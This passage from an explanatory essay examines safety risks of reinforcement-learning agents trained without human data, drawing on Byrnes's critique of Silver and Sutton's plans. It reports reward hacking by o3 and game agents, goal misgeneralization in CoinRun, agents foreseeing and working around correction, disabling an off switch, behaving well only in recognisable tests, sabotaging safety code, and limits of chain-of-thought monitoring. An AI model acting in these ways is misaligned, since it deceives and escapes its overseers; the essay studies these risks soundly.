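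Engineers handle such failures today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to work, and to make money, for quite a while. It stops working once an agent is good enough at planning to foresee the correction and work around it, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

Silver had conceded much of this in advance. On a DeepMind podcast in 2025, the host pointed out that the lowest possible resting heart rate is zero. Silver suggested using human feedback, but said that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research was needed. He has also endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X within about a day. Neither Silver nor Sutton has published what Byrnes asked for, a reward function detailed enough for others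 to criticize.

One reader objected in the comments that AlphaZero became superhuman because it could not fake a win at chess, whereas an agent that can earn rewards with papers that only look good will never learn to do good research. Developers may therefore have to solve the problem of faked success before they can build anything very capable, and the solution might also help with alignment. Byrnes replied that a person with a reward button could avoid this problem by telling the AI to earn a billion dollars and pressing the button only once the money is safely in the bank. The AI would learn to make money without being taught to care about anyone, and the method would stop working once the AI could seize the button.

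That reply assumes an agent that can learn from a single reward at the end of a very long project. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has built one, and the same problem of sparse rewards makes Ineffable's own plan so difficult. The reader's more hopeful story is therefore still possible, but Ineffable is trying to build the kind of agent that would make Byrnes right.

Byrnes returned to the subject in July 2026 with *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, which names Ineffable, Sutton's Oak Lab, LeCun's AMI Labs and his own employer among those taking this approach. He compares it to space travel, which is also terrifying but which people manage by studying everything that can go wrong. He thinks a solution probably exists and that researchers should find it before they make these systems stronger. He predicts that such an AI would exterminate humanity if it could, but no such AI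 exists yet. There is much better evidence for his premise that agents maximise what the code measures.

### Scoring well without doing the job

Researchers call this failure reward hacking. In a well-known early case, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners learned to drive in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured the problem in a much stronger system in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave OpenAI's model o3 two sets of programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which the model had raised its score illegitimately. This happened in about 0.7% of runs on the first set and about 30% on the second, including every run of one task. METR thought the rates differed mainly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the second set. When METR later asked o3 whether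 the user had wanted this kind of behaviour, it said no all ten times.

A system can correctly identify what people mean and still do something else, because its training rewarded the score. A superlearner would be at a greater disadvantage than o3, because it would have no text from which to learn what people mean.

Leaving out human data does not prevent reward hacking either. Byrnes retells a case from a 2018 collection in which a student evolved programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One program won by playing moves so far away that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed. No human player had shown it the trick. Such a bug is easy to fix in a game, but Ineffable wants a great many simulated worlds, each of which needs a reward and may have bugs. An agent that exploits one also wastes GPU-hours, because its reward goes up while it learns nothing useful. The obvious precaution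 is to check progress with a second measure that is not used in training.

A neural network can also serve as the judge, as in Silver and Sutton's scheme. Byrnes objects that searching for the input a network scores highest usually turns up something bizarre. Researchers who looked for the images that an image classifier scored highest got psychedelic patterns. An agent that searches hard enough for high scores from a learned judge is doing the same thing. Designers can penalise the agent for straying from familiar behaviour, but Ineffable wants unfamiliar behaviour. Byrnes also argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that using AIs to help supervise other AIs is unlikely to make agents of this kind safe.

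Some of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind have tried another remedy, called MONA. They train the agent to optimize only for the immediate result of each step, with a discount factor γ close to zero, while an overseer supplies the foresight by judging in advance whether the step is promising. The agent then has nothing to gain from a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. But this is the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton said limits what an agent can discover. Byrnes notes that both groups describe effective plans that people can't follow, which one group calls a danger and the other a goal. He thinks, with regret, that MONA is too restrictive to produce very powerful AI.

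### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. The agent got a reward for touching the coin and became very good at the game.

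The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran straight past the coin to the right-hand end of the level, because it had learned to go right. In every training level, getting the coin and going to the end had required the same moves and earned the same reward, so training could not favour one over the other.

More training levels would not have helped, because the coin would have been on the right in those too. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels helped a great deal. This fix is easy for someone who already knows which two things the agent might confuse.

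In a second game, the agent failed in a different way. It needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good habit. When the researchers supplied plenty of keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, as if the keys were its goal rather than a means to it.

Byrnes draws a parallel with a person who avoids an addictive drug, even though the brain's reward system would score it very highly. The person acts on what they have learned to value, and some people even take medicines that stop the drug from being rewarding. We approve of this in people, but an agent that altered its own reward to protect what it had already learned to want would be very hard to correct.

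### From the simulation to the world

CoinRun is the main reason to doubt that Silver's agents will behave as well outside the simulation as inside it. Suppose an agent treats weaker agents kindly in a million simulated worlds. It may have learned to be kind, or it may have learned that weaker agents are useful trading partners or that attacking them brings a penalty. If all three would produce the same behaviour in every simulated world, researchers can't tell from watching the agent which one it learned.

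How agents behave in a simulation also depends on how it was built. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind put two learning agents in a simple game where they gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other player. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but fired more often when apples were scarce. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in this game, but more cooperative in a hunting game that rewarded teamwork. These results support Silver's claim that simulation can reveal how agents treat each other, but they also mean that agents may be peaceful in a simulation only because it gives them enough resources.

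Real people, unlike the weak characters in a simulation, own the computers and can turn the agent off. A useful simulation would therefore include weak characters who control a strong agent's reward and power supply. DeepMind built small, similar test worlds in 2017, including one where an agent could get more reward by disabling its own off switch. Ineffable could run much richer versions and publish the results without revealing its training methods.

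Even a spotless record has limits. If an agent does something harmful with probability p in each independent test, the chance of seeing no harm in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

as the highest rate that the tests leave plausible. After 30,000 clean tests, p could still be 1 in 10,000. An agent that acted a million times a day could then cause harm about 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the real world resembles the tests, and that the agent can't tell the difference. An agent capable enough to plan around its engineers might behave well in any situation that looked like a test.

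Byrnes disagrees with people who hope that kindness would emerge by itself because cooperative groups of agents would beat treacherous ones, much as happened in human evolution. He argues that evolution searched over reward functions, whereas programmers usually write one by hand. He cites an estimate that evolution used about as much computing as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents are a small exception, but the search that shaped their internal rewards only adjusted how much each agent valued a fixed list of game events. Byrnes expects that no setting of such weights would produce an agent that cared about people, because nobody yet knows what the weights should apply to.

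### What goes missing without human text

LLM developers have a safety tool that Ineffable may have to do without. Their models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, and people or other programs can read them. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) explained in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on a hard enough problem, a model can't do all the work in a single pass through its network. It has to write down partial results and read them back, which puts some of its reasoning in the text.

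OpenAI researchers had tested the idea earlier that year on a model that cheated at programming tasks. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that had access only to its actions. The written reasoning is an incomplete record, though. Anthropic found in 2025 that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint only about a quarter of the time when it had used one to reach an answer.

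Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile, warning that heavy reinforcement learning on results alone could make the text drift away from readable language, because the reward doesn't depend on whether people can understand it. New designs that reason in lists of numbers would leave no reasoning text to read. A superlearner combines both risks from the start. Silver and Sutton look forward to reasoning without human language, arguing that more efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist, and Huang and Lin present "non-human strategies for reasoning" as one of the benefits.

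Researchers could still inspect the system in other ways. In 2022 a team from DeepMind and Google, working with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts, such as king safety. They found many of them, although the program had trained without any human games. An agent that plans with a world model could also show people the outcome it predicts for each plan. These methods are slower than reading a sentence, and the chess team could find only the concepts it searched for.

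The second loss is the human values that a model picks up from pre-training. Byrnes points out that pre-training turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that reads a lot of polite conversation becomes likely to write politely, without needing a reason to. A reinforcement-learning agent gets information from what it observes, but not behaviour. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but not that pushing in is wrong, unless its reward penalises pushing in. Byrnes is therefore willing to take much of an LLM's niceness at face value, but not a superlearner's.

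Mhatre argues that human text also teaches a system bad habits, and some evidence supports this. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. As it learned to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including trying to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The model had probably learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways, and had begun to behave like them. A superlearner would not have learned this association, because it would not have been trained on human writing.

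A self-taught system could still learn to deceive. Silver co-wrote the 2022 paper on DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego by self-play, without any human games. Stratego players hide the identity of their pieces, and DeepNash learned to bluff because bluffing wins games. For example, it would advance a weak piece as though it were a strong one. Removing human text therefore removes one source of deceit, but a system can still learn to deceive in any environment that rewards it.

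This exchange currently looks bad for safety. LLMs learn some dishonest habits from people, but developers can often read their reasoning, and the models can roughly predict what people would object to. Ineffable could recover some of these advantages by teaching its agents a human language after they have learned to think, so that people could ask them to explain themselves. But the agents would have learned the language as another way to earn reward, and their explanations would be honest only if the training rewarded honesty and somebody could check them.
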